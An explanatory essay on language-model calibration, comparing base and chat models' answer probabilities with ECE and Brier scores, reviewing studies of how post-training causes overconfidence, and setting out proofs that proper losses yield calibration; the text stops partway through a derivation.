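# What the loss of calibration after preference fine-tuning shows about where a language model's credence resides

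## What is calibration, and whose credence could it reveal?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. When the text is a multiple-choice question, the next piece is the answer, and its probability looks a lot like a measure of how sure the model is. Calibration is the match between these probabilities and how often the answers are right. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct.

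To make a chat assistant, companies first train a network to predict text, which produces a base model (or pretrained model). They then train it further to answer as an assistant, which produces a chat model. On multiple-choice tests, base models tend to be well calibrated, while chat models tend to be overconfident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows this change for GPT-4.

Suppose a base model and the chat model made from it are both asked which planet has the shortest day: (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Neptune. The base model puts 60% on Jupiter and the chat model puts 95% there. These figures are only illustrative, but the shift is usually in this direction. Both models pick the right answer, and the chat model began as an exact copy of the base model. Which number, if either, is the model's belief about Jupiter? One could choose 60%, because a base model's probabilities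 tend to match how often its answers are right, or 95%, because people talk to the chat model. One could also reject the question because a text predictor has no beliefs to measure. The loss of calibration seems relevant to choosing among these answers, but whether it helps depends on what these probabilities represent.

### How a letter gets a probability

The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score $x_k$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

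$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}$$

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes training as a long series of small corrections. The network predicts a token of real text from the tokens before it. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the penalty, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that penalty. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so if a forum post names Saturn, Saturn is the right prediction for that post even if the post is wrong.

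To get an answer from a base model, an experimenter writes a document for it to continue. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses a document that opens with a line introducing a multiple-choice question and its answer, then gives the question and four lettered options, and stops after the word "Answer:". The next token should be a letter. The model doesn't have to write anything, because the experimenter can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly from the network's output.

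The four probabilities add up to less than one, because the model also gives some probability to other continuations, such as "The" or a line break. If the letters get 0.08, 0.48, 0.16 and 0.08, the total is 0.80. Dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and the 0.60 is the model's answer probability for Jupiter. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) gets the same result in one step by applying the softmax to the option tokens alone.

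That division matters more than it seems to. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, split the raw probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

Here $F$ is the format of the reply. In the example, the model gives a probability of 0.80 to a letter coming next and, given that one does, 0.60 to Jupiter, which multiply to 0.48. Only the 0.60 has to do with planets. When He and colleagues gave base models a question with no solved examples, the models put little probability on the letters, and their raw probabilities were underconfident. With a few solved examples to show the format, the same models looked well calibrated.

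All of this depends on a single token representing the whole answer, which is why the research relies so heavily on multiple-choice questions. Asked an open question about the capital of France, a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that it isn't clear how to turn the probabilities of all those tokens into a confidence in the meaning the answers share. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, argue for showing the model the answer options first for the same reason. Without them, "Washington" competes for probability with "George Washington, the first US president".

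The drawback of the convenient multiple-choice format, as Kadavath and colleagues also note, is that the model only has to weigh a few concrete options against one another. A model that assigns Jupiter 60% among those four planets may not assign it 60% when asked only whether Jupiter is the answer, true or false.

### From base model to chat model

Post-training, the further training that makes a chat model, usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example replies in the style they want and train the model on them, still by next-token prediction. Preference fine-tuning then uses comparisons in which someone has marked one of two replies to a prompt as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons, then adjust the language model until its replies earn high rewards.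 Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, using a loss that raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

A chat model's input is normally formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant is a character of sorts, usually called a persona, whose manner and self-description have been shaped by post-training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues test a chat model in this format, they put the question in the user's message, start the assistant's reply with "Answer:", and read the probabilities of the four letters at that point. So the 95% in the example is the same kind of quantity as the 60%.

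A token probability is a different quantity from a stated confidence such as "I'm 95% sure", which is text the model generates token by token. Users of a chat assistant normally see only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

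### Credence

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* ties the idea to action through betting: if your credence in a proposition is $a$, then you should find it acceptable to pay up to $100 × $a$ for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true. On Jupiter, a credence of 0.6 makes the ticket worth $60 and a credence of 0.95 makes it worth $95. (The entry presents this as a toy version, and for good reason. Someone who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price, however sure she is.)

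Keeling and Street describe two old views of what a credence is. Mentalists hold that it is a real state of mind which, together with what the agent wants, causes what the agent does. Behaviourists treat it as a formal device, a number that a theorist can derive from a consistent pattern of choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence generally mean the mentalist kind, because these researchers offer their measurements as insight into how the model works, which a mere summary of its choices would not provide.

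On either view, a credence is about a proposition, such as that Jupiter has the shortest day of the four, whereas an answer probability belongs to a token, such as the letter B at a certain place in a text. Inferring a credence from that probability requires an argument, and also a decision about what has the credence, if anything does. It could be the trained network, the assistant persona, or the writer of the text that the model is predicting, who for a base model could be nearly anyone.

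### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the model's confidence. Calibration is perfect when

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

So out of a hundred predictions made at 0.8, eighty should be right. No finite test can check this for every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots these, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, while those for an overconfident model fall below it.

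The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins, where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. On ten of them its confidence is 0.6 and it gets six right, so the gap is zero. On the other ten its confidence is 0.9 and it gets seven right, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.10. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of about 0.07 for the base version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 (8B) and about 0.17 for its chat version.

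The choice of bins can hide errors. If a model gets eight out of ten answers right at 0.6 confidence and six out of ten right at 0.8, each group is off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2 when each group has its own bin. If all twenty answers share one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions. Papers also differ in which probabilities they include. Kadavath and colleagues compute ECE from the model's top answer only, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include all four options of every question. When the four probabilities sum to one and one option is correct, the average probability and the average accuracy are both 0.25, so a model can't be overconfident on average. Its overconfidence shows up as high probabilities that are too high and low ones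 that are too low. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and comparisons between a base model and its chat version are safest within a single study.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

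A lower Brier score is better. In the first twenty-question example, the score is 0.245. If the model had lowered its 0.9s to 0.7 to match its seven right answers in ten, the score would have been 0.225. Giving 0.65 for every question, since thirteen of the twenty answers are right, would also bring the ECE to zero. But the Brier score would then be 0.2275, slightly worse, because the model would no longer separate the questions it does better on from the rest. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by giving its true probabilities.

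Calibration also differs from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the case of a model that always answers with 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers to trust. A model that assigns 25% to each of four options, whatever the question, is also perfectly calibrated. A model that is always fully confident and right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, yet it is the most accurate of the three. Post-training can therefore raise a model's test score and worsen its calibration at the same time.

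Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, on a particular set of questions. The fact that Jupiter is correct doesn't make 95% the better-calibrated number, and if the answer had been Saturn, that alone wouldn't have shown that 60% was too high.

### Three readings of the change

On the mixture reading, a base model's 60% is an average over the authors who might have written the page, weighted by how likely each one is. Perhaps six in ten of them would write B and the rest something else, all of them certain of their answers. Then none of them is 60% sure of any answer, and the base model's probability is no one's credence, however well calibrated it is. Post-training narrows the possible authors to one character, the assistant, and the 95% reflects how reliably that character answers B. If this reading is right, a base model's probabilities should shift with cues about who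 is writing, even when the question stays the same.

On the distortion reading, by contrast, the network has a credence about Jupiter, and the base model's 60% answer probability fairly reflects it. Post-training then adds a persona that seems more certain than this credence warrants. The chat model still has a credence close to 60%, and its 95% misrepresents it. If so, researchers should be able to recover a calibrated estimate from inside a chat model without teaching the model anything new about which answers are right.

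The training-objective reading assumes less than either of the other two. Next-token prediction penalises probabilities that are too high or too low, so a base model ends up near the true frequencies. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model that was right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident could cut its loss by lowering those probabilities, and training should find such a simple improvement. Preference fine-tuning rewards the replies that raters prefer, which doesn't require the probability of B to match the rate at which B is correct. On this reading, the 60% and the 95% are just the results of two kinds of training, and neither number alone shows that a credence resides in the network or in the persona. The reading predicts that calibration will depend on what is rewarded, so a preference stage that rewarded calibrated probabilities would produce them with the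 same network and the same persona.

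## Are base models calibrated and chat models overconfident?

The three readings are attempts to explain one pattern, in which a base model's answer probabilities match its accuracy and a chat model's are too high. As far as anyone has checked, the pattern is real, and it appears in Anthropic's 2022 models, GPT-4, and all six pairs of open models in a June 2026 comparison. But the base model is calibrated only if it is fairly large and the question is in a suitable format. The chat models in these comparisons have also gone through several kinds of training, not only preference fine-tuning.

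### Anthropic's models and GPT-4

Kadavath and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's base models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests for language models, as well as MMLU and three other sets, including LogiQA and TruthfulQA. The largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, which consists of logic puzzles that were difficult for language models at the time, and on TruthfulQA, which includes tempting false answers. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and again when the prompt included five solved examples.

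Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks, which is evidence against the idea that a model is calibrated simply because it knows the answers.

Chat models got much less attention. In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues took models that Anthropic had made from the same base models by RLHF, with the aim of making them helpful and harmless, and plotted calibration curves for them on three evaluations. The curves looked very poor. The text gives no ECE for them, so the size of the damage is hard to compare with later results. It didn't surprise the researchers, who expected reinforcement learning to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever behaviour earns the most reward. (They also found that a single temperature adjustment removed most of the error.)

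A year later OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-4, plotting the calibration of the base model and the post-trained model on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI calls the base model "highly calibrated" and says that post-training hurts calibration significantly. Outsiders can't repeat the test, since OpenAI has never made the base model public.

In the same report, OpenAI gave both versions the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so post-training changed how much probability the model put on its answers but left its average accuracy about the same. Some individual scores changed more, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a US chemistry olympiad exam and falling from 91.4% to 86.2% on the SAT's mathematics section. The calibration plots also used different questions. Still, GPT-4 did no worse on the exams overall, as it would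 have if it had lost its calibration by forgetting things.

### Six open pairs

The best current evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who tested a smaller and a larger model from each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. The developers have released both the base and chat versions of all six models, so anyone can run the comparison.

Earlier studies had usually given the chat model its questions as a conversation and the base model its questions as a plain document, so both the training and the prompt differed. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran each chat model twice on MMLU, once with the same plain document as the base model and once with the question inside its chat template, the usual layout of user and assistant turns. Each cell below lists the base model, the chat model without the template, and the chat model with it, in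 that order.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8 → 68.8 → 69.1 | 0.07 → 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.19 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0 → 78.6 → 79.3 | 0.06 → 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.14 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7 → 69.8 → 73.0 | 0.04 → 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.24 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4 → 82.1 → 83.2 | 0.04 → 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.11 → 0.13 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5 → 57.0 → 58.1 | 0.06 → 0.38 → 0.42 | 0.20 → 0.38 → 0.42 |
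| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0 → 74.4 → 74.5 | 0.10 → 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.23 → 0.24 |

Every chat model gets more answers right than its base model but is worse calibrated. The Brier scores rose even though the gain in accuracy should have lowered them. Within each family, the larger model loses some calibration, but less than the smaller one.

On average, the training alone adds 0.131 to the ECE and the template adds another 0.027. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the training is the main cause and the template aggravates it. That is true on average, but Qwen and Gemma heavily influence the average. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the training adds 0.051 and the template 0.049, and for the 70B model the template adds slightly more than the training does. For Qwen3 (4B), the template adds almost nothing. The template's share of the overconfidence therefore seems to vary between developers' recipes.

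I would not lean on the exact figures, a cautious reader might say, and there are grounds for that.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they score all four options of every question, but their numbers fit a score for the top answer alone. Gemma 3 (4B) with its template is right 58% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.42. An average over four options could not exceed about 0.36 at that accuracy, whatever probabilities the model gave. If only the top answer counts, a model that is always certain and is wrong 42% of the time scores 0.42. On that interpretation, Gemma 3 (4B) is close to certain of nearly all its answers, and Qwen3 (4B), which is right 73% of the time with an ECE of 0.24, has an average confidence of about 97%.

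The test also looks small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If the test is that size, one percentage point of accuracy is about three questions, so some of the gains in accuracy could be noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance, which is about what the base models show. Chance can't explain a rise in ECE from 0.04 to 0.24, or from 0.06 to 0.42. It could explain a good part of the rise for Llama 3.1 (70B), although ECE would be unlikely to rise in all six pairs by chance.

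Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly for their confidence in each of the four options in turn. In one version the model stated a percentage, and in another it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". In a third, they asked whether the option was correct and recorded the probability of the word "true". The chat models did worse than their base models on all three measures, with or without the template.

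The base models' stated percentages on this test were poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52, even though their answer probabilities on the same benchmark were well calibrated. For comparison, a model that always wrote "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75, because three of every four options are wrong, and the chat version of Gemma 3 (4B) reached 0.71. The good calibration of base models therefore applies to the probabilities of certain tokens and doesn't extend to what the models write about their own confidence. Anyone who wants to treat the answer probability as the model's credence has to explain why the stated percentage isn't an equally good candidate.

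### When a base model looks calibrated

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of model size most clearly. The study used Pythia, a suite of eight research models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Every size was decently calibrated at predicting ordinary text, with an ECE below 0.1. On MMLU, however, none of the models did much better than guessing, even with five solved examples, and the small ones were far too confident in their answers. The ECE fell steadily as the models grew, while accuracy stayed flat.

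Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models are more aware of what they can't do. It would be plainer to say that their probabilities fell towards the level of a guess, which was where they should have been. In either case, the smallest Pythia models show that a model can predict text well without giving calibrated answers to exam questions.

Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through its saved checkpoints. On ordinary text, its calibration settled at a good level early in training, while its accuracy kept rising throughout. On MMLU, its calibration kept improving although its accuracy hardly moved, until the ECE rose at the last checkpoint. They think this may be a sign of overfitting, but they had no later checkpoints to test. When they repeated the size comparison on other model families, calibration improved steadily with size in Llama 2 and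 two others, but the original LLaMA had outliers.

Calibration also depends on the format of the prompt. He et al. tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks, from exam questions to judging whether a film review is positive. They compared these with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chat version, and Vicuna, a chat model built on the first Llama. Models that were underconfident without solved examples in the prompt became well calibrated with five, and this change was largest in the big base models.

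If solved examples work by showing the model that a letter should come next, another hint about the format should have much the same effect. He et al. tried ending the prompt with an opening bracket, after which little but a letter makes sense. Adding solved examples then changed the base models' confidence and calibration less than it had without the bracket. This fits the idea that the examples mostly settle the form of the reply and leave the relative weight of the options alone. The problem also looked larger because they used the letters' raw probabilities without rescaling them to add up to one.

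Solved examples don't always improve calibration, though. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) tested Llama 2 (7B) with zero to eight examples in the prompt. Going from none to eight lowered the ECE from 0.102 to 0.053 in one test but raised it in two others, from 0.125 to 0.222 and from 0.044 to 0.083. Results with a single example were sometimes very unstable, with an ECE of 0.222 ± 0.190 in the worst case. The conflict with He and colleagues is smaller than it looks, since the largest model in their results, Llama 2 (70B), followed the pattern most consistently. A 7B model may learn the format from a few examples but also be thrown off by their particular content.

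Even a large model in a good format is sometimes poorly calibrated. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy dropped and calibration got much worse. Their 52B model was biased against choosing that option, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't remove the bias. They also turned BIG-Bench questions into true-or-false judgements about a single proposed answer. On these, the 52B model was well calibrated except near the two ends of the probability scale, where it was overconfident. The claim that base models are calibrated therefore applies more narrowly, to large base models choosing among concrete, visible options in a familiar layout.

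### Why better prompts don't rescue chat models

He et al. tested more or less directly whether chat models look poorly calibrated only because researchers use the wrong prompt, as may be the case for base models. Adding five solved examples to the prompt changed how readily the chat models answered with a letter, but had only a marginal effect on their calibration and made it worse on some tasks. Averaged over the tasks, every chat model had a higher ECE than its base model. Among the larger models, the accuracy gap between the two versions narrowed or reversed, but the calibration gap remained.

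The one partial exception was He and colleagues' conversational layout, in which solved examples did improve the chat models' calibration. Without examples, the models were underconfident when they had to answer with a bare letter and overconfident when the prompt supplied the opening bracket. Examples helped in both cases, but only brought calibration level with the plain layout, where the models were already overconfident.

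Of the two factors from the previous section, a small format factor $p(F \mid x)$ explains the base model's underconfidence, but the format factor can't explain the chat model's overconfidence. It is already high in a chat model, and because it can't exceed one, it can only lower the raw probability of an answer. The excess confidence must come from the other factor, $p(y \mid x, F)$, which is the weight of one option against the rest. Claims about credence concern this second factor, so the loss of calibration isn't just an effect of how chat models phrase their replies.

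Overconfidence varies greatly by subject. He et al. list the ECE of Llama-2-Chat (70B) for each part of MMLU. It is 0.05 for high-school government and politics and 0.06 for marketing, but 0.26 for abstract algebra, 0.31 for professional law and 0.37 for moral scenarios. A model that was highly confident in nearly all its answers would produce a spread like this, because its calibration error would rise with its error rate. A chat model can therefore look well calibrated on an easy test without being any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

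### Which part of post-training is responsible?

The two models in a released pair, such as Llama 3.1 and its chat version, differ by supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and anything else the developer did in between. The six-pair comparison therefore shows that post-training as a whole damages calibration, but it can't show whether preference fine-tuning is the cause.

Zhu and colleagues did the training themselves, so they could measure calibration after each stage. They started with the 7B version of LLaMA and used supervised fine-tuning on one of two datasets. Alpaca contains instructions and replies that an OpenAI model generated from a small set of human-written tasks, while OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. The researchers cut both datasets to the same size for a fair comparison and trained for three passes over the data.

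Supervised fine-tuning generally hurt calibration, and Alpaca hurt it more than OpenAssistant did. After one pass over the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had become better at following the instructions in the prompt. Further passes undid the improvement. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to variety, since Alpaca's replies are more alike in meaning than those written by OpenAssistant's volunteers. They admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition.

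Zhu and colleagues then ran RLHF on the Alpaca-trained model and found no significant further damage to calibration, even after three passes. RLHF may have looked harmless because they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones, so the model changed little. Their own tests of supervised fine-tuning show that LoRA protects calibration. Further passes with LoRA often changed the ECE by only about 0.001, while ordinary fine-tuning made it visibly worse. The experiment therefore can't establish that supervised fine-tuning, rather than preference fine-tuning, is to blame. The rankings that trained the reward model also came from GPT-4 rather than people, which is another difference from how companies were building chat models at the time.

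In 7B models tested after each training stage, He and colleagues found that confidence rose with supervised fine-tuning and again with preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) departs further from Zhu and colleagues, arguing that supervised fine-tuning yields well-calibrated confidence while reinforcement learning and DPO produce the overconfidence. These studies used different models, data and training methods, so they may not contradict each other. But together they make it unsafe to assume that preference fine-tuning alone causes the gap in calibration between a base model and its chat version.

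The base models may not be a clean baseline either, because developers choose what goes into the pretraining data and can include more than ordinary text. OpenAI put part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked answers, into GPT-4's pretraining data, and later discovered that portions of BIG-Bench had got in by accident. If the developers of newer base models add exam questions or instructions with model replies, those models have already had some of the training that post-training is meant to provide. This might partly explain why the base models in the six-pair comparison were well calibrated without solved examples, while the older Llama models needed five. Differences in prompts and scoring could also explain it, and we can't distinguish these explanations by comparing released pairs.

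### Missing figures for the newest models

OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine later releases: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine report dozens of results on capability and safety. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases.

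Outside researchers can compare an open model's calibration before and after fine-tuning, as they have with Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They usually can't do this for a closed model, because the comparison requires token probabilities from both the base and chat models. A company may let customers see some of these from its chat model, but companies rarely give access to the base model.

The limited evidence available on closed chat models is consistent with overconfidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that on MMLU, GPT-4o gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 22.7% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. This doesn't prove overconfidence, since a model could in principle be right every time it is certain, but a single mistake among those answers would show that certainty wasn't warranted. The figures also don't show what probabilities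 the base versions would have given.

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is B, the model is almost certain to output that letter, so the letter's probability mostly measures whether the model will stick to its own conclusion. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that researchers should look at the calibration of the whole chain in such models, because an overconfident mistake early on can lead to a wrong final answer. The comparisons between base and chat models described here use the probability of a letter without any reasoning before it, so they provide little evidence about how sure a reasoning model is when it begins.

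## Why would predicting text make a model calibrated?

Base models become calibrated even though developers train them only to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that is part proof and part conjecture. They start from the way pretraining penalises predictions and argue that, to be calibrated, a model must be able to estimate what it is about to answer, a condition that has surprisingly little to do with truth.

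### What a wrong probability costs

For each token of training text, the penalty is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to that token. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. The penalty is about 0.11 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 for one it gave 0.01.

Suppose that after questions of a certain kind, the next token is B 70% of the time and A the other 30%. A model that can't tell these questions apart gives B the same probability $q$ every time and leaves $1-q$ for A. Its average loss is

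$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

| Probability given to B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.693 | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.639 | 0.765 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest at 0.7, the only point where its slope, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero. For any other frequency $p$, the same calculation puts the minimum at $q = p$. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. In this example it also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Raising the prediction from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.154 to the average loss, while lowering it to 0.5 adds 0.082.

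Some rewards that seem sensible lack this property. If training rewarded the model with the probability it had put on the actual answer, the average reward would be $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so training would favor complete certainty.

### Why a proper score isn't enough

A proper score guarantees only that the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. No real network reaches that minimum, and one that falls short could still be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case in which minimising cross-entropy makes calibration worse.

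The case uses logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to data with two classes. The classes are equally common. One is spread evenly along a line from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so both are equally likely in the overlap from −1 to 1, and only one occurs on either side of it. A predictor that gave 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help tell the classes apart. The fitted curve has a lower loss because it separates the two ends, but it also climbs steadily through the overlap, so where it gives 0.65, the real frequency is still 0.5.

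A rule that replaced 0.65 with 0.5 would lower the loss further, but no S-shaped curve can follow that rule. Błasiok and colleagues prove that missed corrections of this sort are all there is to miscalibration. Write $f(x)$ for the predicted probability, $y$ for the outcome and $\ell$ for a loss whose only minimum is at the true probability, as with cross-entropy. Then $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every rule $\kappa$ that relabels its outputs,

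$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))]$$

If a model gives 0.7 on questions where it is right 60% of the time, relabelling 0.7 as 0.6 lowers its average log loss on them by about 0.023 nats. Any miscalibrated model can be improved this way. If the model is calibrated, its probabilities already match the observed frequencies, so any relabelling would worsen its average result under a proper score.

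Calibration requires much less than predicting well, and it doesn't prevent false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model with no information about someone's birthday could be perfectly calibrated by giving each date a probability of 1/365, but a date drawn from those probabilities would nearly always be wrong.

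Large networks may meet this condition because, unlike the S-shaped curve, they can express the corrections. Błasiok and colleagues offer a heuristic argument that a few extra layers are enough to make simple corrections to a network's outputs, so a network trained until no easy gains remain should already have made them.

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering a small change to the model. They take all the texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss equals the model's total probability for those texts minus their real share. If the total is 0.7 and the real share is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, so lowering $s$ slightly below 1 reduces the loss. Training shouldn't stop at that point if the network is flexible enough to approximate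 the change. Their measure uses only one threshold, so it is weaker than ECE.

Both arguments need the loss to be low on new text, but training lowers it on the training text. With a small dataset, the two losses can diverge. Błasiok and colleagues think this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, was poorly calibrated. Language models train on so much text that the two losses are nearly the same. Training habits also differ. Nakkiran and colleagues note that people who train language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while people who train classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss starts to rise.

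### From letters to meanings

On a multiple-choice question where Jupiter is option B, lowering the model's confidence in Jupiter means lowering the probability of the token B. The answer to an open question can be worded in several ways, so there is no single token to adjust, and the loss has no term for the meaning those wordings share.

Nakkiran and colleagues get around this by putting the same question to a model 50 times, sampling each reply from the model's own probabilities, and grouping the replies by meaning. If the question is what the capital of France is, and 35 replies give Paris in some wording, 10 give Rome and 5 give Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if its answers with confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

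In symbols, let $B_x(z)$ be the group to which a reply $z$ to question $x$ belongs. The probability of group $k$ is the total probability of all its wordings:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\, B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

The confidence $c$ is the probability of the largest group, $k^*$, and the 50 samples give an estimate of it. When a program can't extract a final number, another language model, Qwen3-14B, reduces each reply to its core answer. For the non-mathematical questions, it also judges which answers mean the same thing. The measured confidence therefore depends partly on how accurately Qwen3-14B performs these steps.

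### What is proved and what isn't

To correct a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, one can now multiply the probability of every reply in the largest group by the same factor and rescale. The factor may depend on the confidence $c$ but not on the wording:

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\tau(c)}\, p(z \mid x) & \text{if } B_x(z) = k^* \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

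Here $\tau$ is any function from confidences to numbers between −1 and 1. A factor of about 0.64 turns a confidence of 0.7 into 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss. With $y$ as the reference reply,

$$P\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid c\bigr) = c \;\text{ for all } c \iff \mathbb{E}[-\ln p(y \mid x)] \le \mathbb{E}[-\ln \tilde{p}(y \mid x)] \;\text{ for all } \tau$$

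The condition on the right is called local loss optimality. It's local because the model only has to beat these adjusted versions of itself, not every possible model.

Turning on an adjustment $\tau$ very slightly changes the loss at the rate $\mathbb{E}[\tau(c)(c - a)]$, where $a$ is 1 if the largest group is right and 0 if it's wrong. If that rate weren't zero, either $\tau$ or its opposite would lower the loss. So when no adjustment helps, the rate is zero for every $\tau$, including one that acts only on questions with a confidence of 0.7, and the accuracy on those questions must be 0.7. Conversely, if accuracy matches confidence at every level, the rate is zero for every $\tau$, and because cross-entropy is convex in these adjustments, none of them can lower the loss.

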